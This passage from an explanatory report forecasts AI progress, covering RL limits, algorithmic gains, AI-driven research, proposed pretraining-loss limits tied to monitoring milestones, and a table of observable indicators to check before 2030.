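Nesov gives a more specific reason why progress might stall, which is that RL may mostly bring out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with RL did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. If the base model sets the limit, more RL will eventually stop helping, and further progress will depend on pretraining. Nesov expected this question to be mostly settled by 2028. For most users,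 though, getting the right answer on the first attempt is far more valuable than getting it once in 400 attempts.

### Better algorithms and AI researchers

Better training methods and data could make up for some of the missing compute. Patel and Han found that they produced a 1.9-fold annual gain in small models. Combined with fivefold annual growth in actual compute, that gain would increase effective compute 9.5-fold a year. If actual compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov expects after budgets level off, methods and data would have to improve 6.8-fold a year for effective compute to keep growing at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale, that is three times as fast as the 1.9-fold gain. The required speedup may be different for frontier models.

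AI models might provide the extra speed by doing AI research themselves. Epoch AI lists this as one of the few developments that could push progress above its trend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes AI as having advanced extremely fast since about the summer of 2026. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for training after pretraining to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then design still better models.

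However, AI researchers would need compute for their experiments, just as human researchers do. If waiting for experiments takes up 40% of a research project's time, the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast even if AI did all the other work instantly. To reach a threefold speedup, a lab would also have to run fewer or smaller experiments, or learn more from each one. Slower growth in compute would make this harder, and Epoch AI expects it to make new algorithms harder to find. There is also some evidence that new methods depend on increases in compute.

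Slower compute growth would take time to affect progress. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if labs stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because labs would learn to use what they had more efficiently. Labs also need time to learn to use much larger training systems. The commenter therefore expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

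### Deliberate limits

Labs or governments might also slow AI on purpose. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. In November, Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps by Anthropic.

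Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made the most specific proposal for a limit on training. He wants developers to agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and to promise not to pass the first limit until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning that models write out. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be.

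OpenAI could reach that range soon. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the rate METR measured for 2026, or in a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4. Developers would therefore have to agree on a limit in the first half of 2027 to be sure of having one in time.

A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute, which becomes less effective every year if labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Tenobrus, the METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers loss for this reason but isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

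But labs would first have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a text equally well but one uses 30% more tokens, its loss would be 0.69 when the other's is 0.90, and it would appear to have reached Pachocki's range. Measuring loss per character would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared test.

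Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cheating and about what happens when the limit ends. A company could train its model to predict several tokens at once, or include data that makes the loss look worse, and auditors might struggle to decide whether this was cheating. Labs would also keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using. If methods improved 1.9-fold a year and compute grew fourfold a year, a lab that abandoned the limit after two years could train with 58 times as much effective compute as when it began. Rivals might also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would give more time, but they would prefer it to restrict research on better pretraining methods as well.

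A limit on loss would not directly reduce demand for chips. Labs could keep buying them for RL, experiments and customers, and labs with five-year leases would have to keep paying. Methods that improve a model without retraining it would become more valuable because the limit would still allow them.

Karpf objects to letting AI companies decide how fast to go. He notes that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and is preparing to sell shares. A company in that position could benefit from rules that keep its competitors behind, even if its safety concerns are sincere. Voluntary limits would also depend on every leading lab keeping its promise with billions of dollars in revenue at stake.

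### Observations that would tell the forecasts apart

Several of these forecasts will be possible to check before 2030. The figures below extend the growth rates given above.

| When | What to look at | How to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | OpenAI's pretraining loss | At 0.70 or below, the fast decline of 2026 has continued. At the average rate since GPT-4, it would take until mid-2028. |
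| End of 2027 | The largest known training run | About 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP would match fourfold annual growth since Grok 4. Less than 5 × 10²⁷ would mean growth below 2.5-fold. |
| End of 2027 | OpenAI's power capacity | About 12 gigawatts would match its forecast. Less than 8 would mean that its capacity had grown no more than twofold a year. |
| January 2028 | Meta's Hyperion site | If it has the capacity of 3.7 million H100s, very large sites take less time to build than Epoch AI thought in 2025. |
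| Early 2028 | The largest companies' capex plans for 2028 | If they are about 70% higher than in 2027, the recent trend has continued. If they are flat, the slowdown that Nesov describes has probably begun. |
| Late 2028 | OpenAI and Anthropic's share of world compute | About 40% would match Epoch AI's illustration. A share still near 20% would mean they were growing no faster than the industry. |

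Capex figures will be the most reliable, since large public companies have to report them. Training compute will be the hardest to check, because an apparent slowdown may only mean that labs have become more secretive. A capability index such as Epoch AI's can show whether models are still improving, but the full effect of a 2029 compute slowdown may not appear in it until 2031 or 2032.
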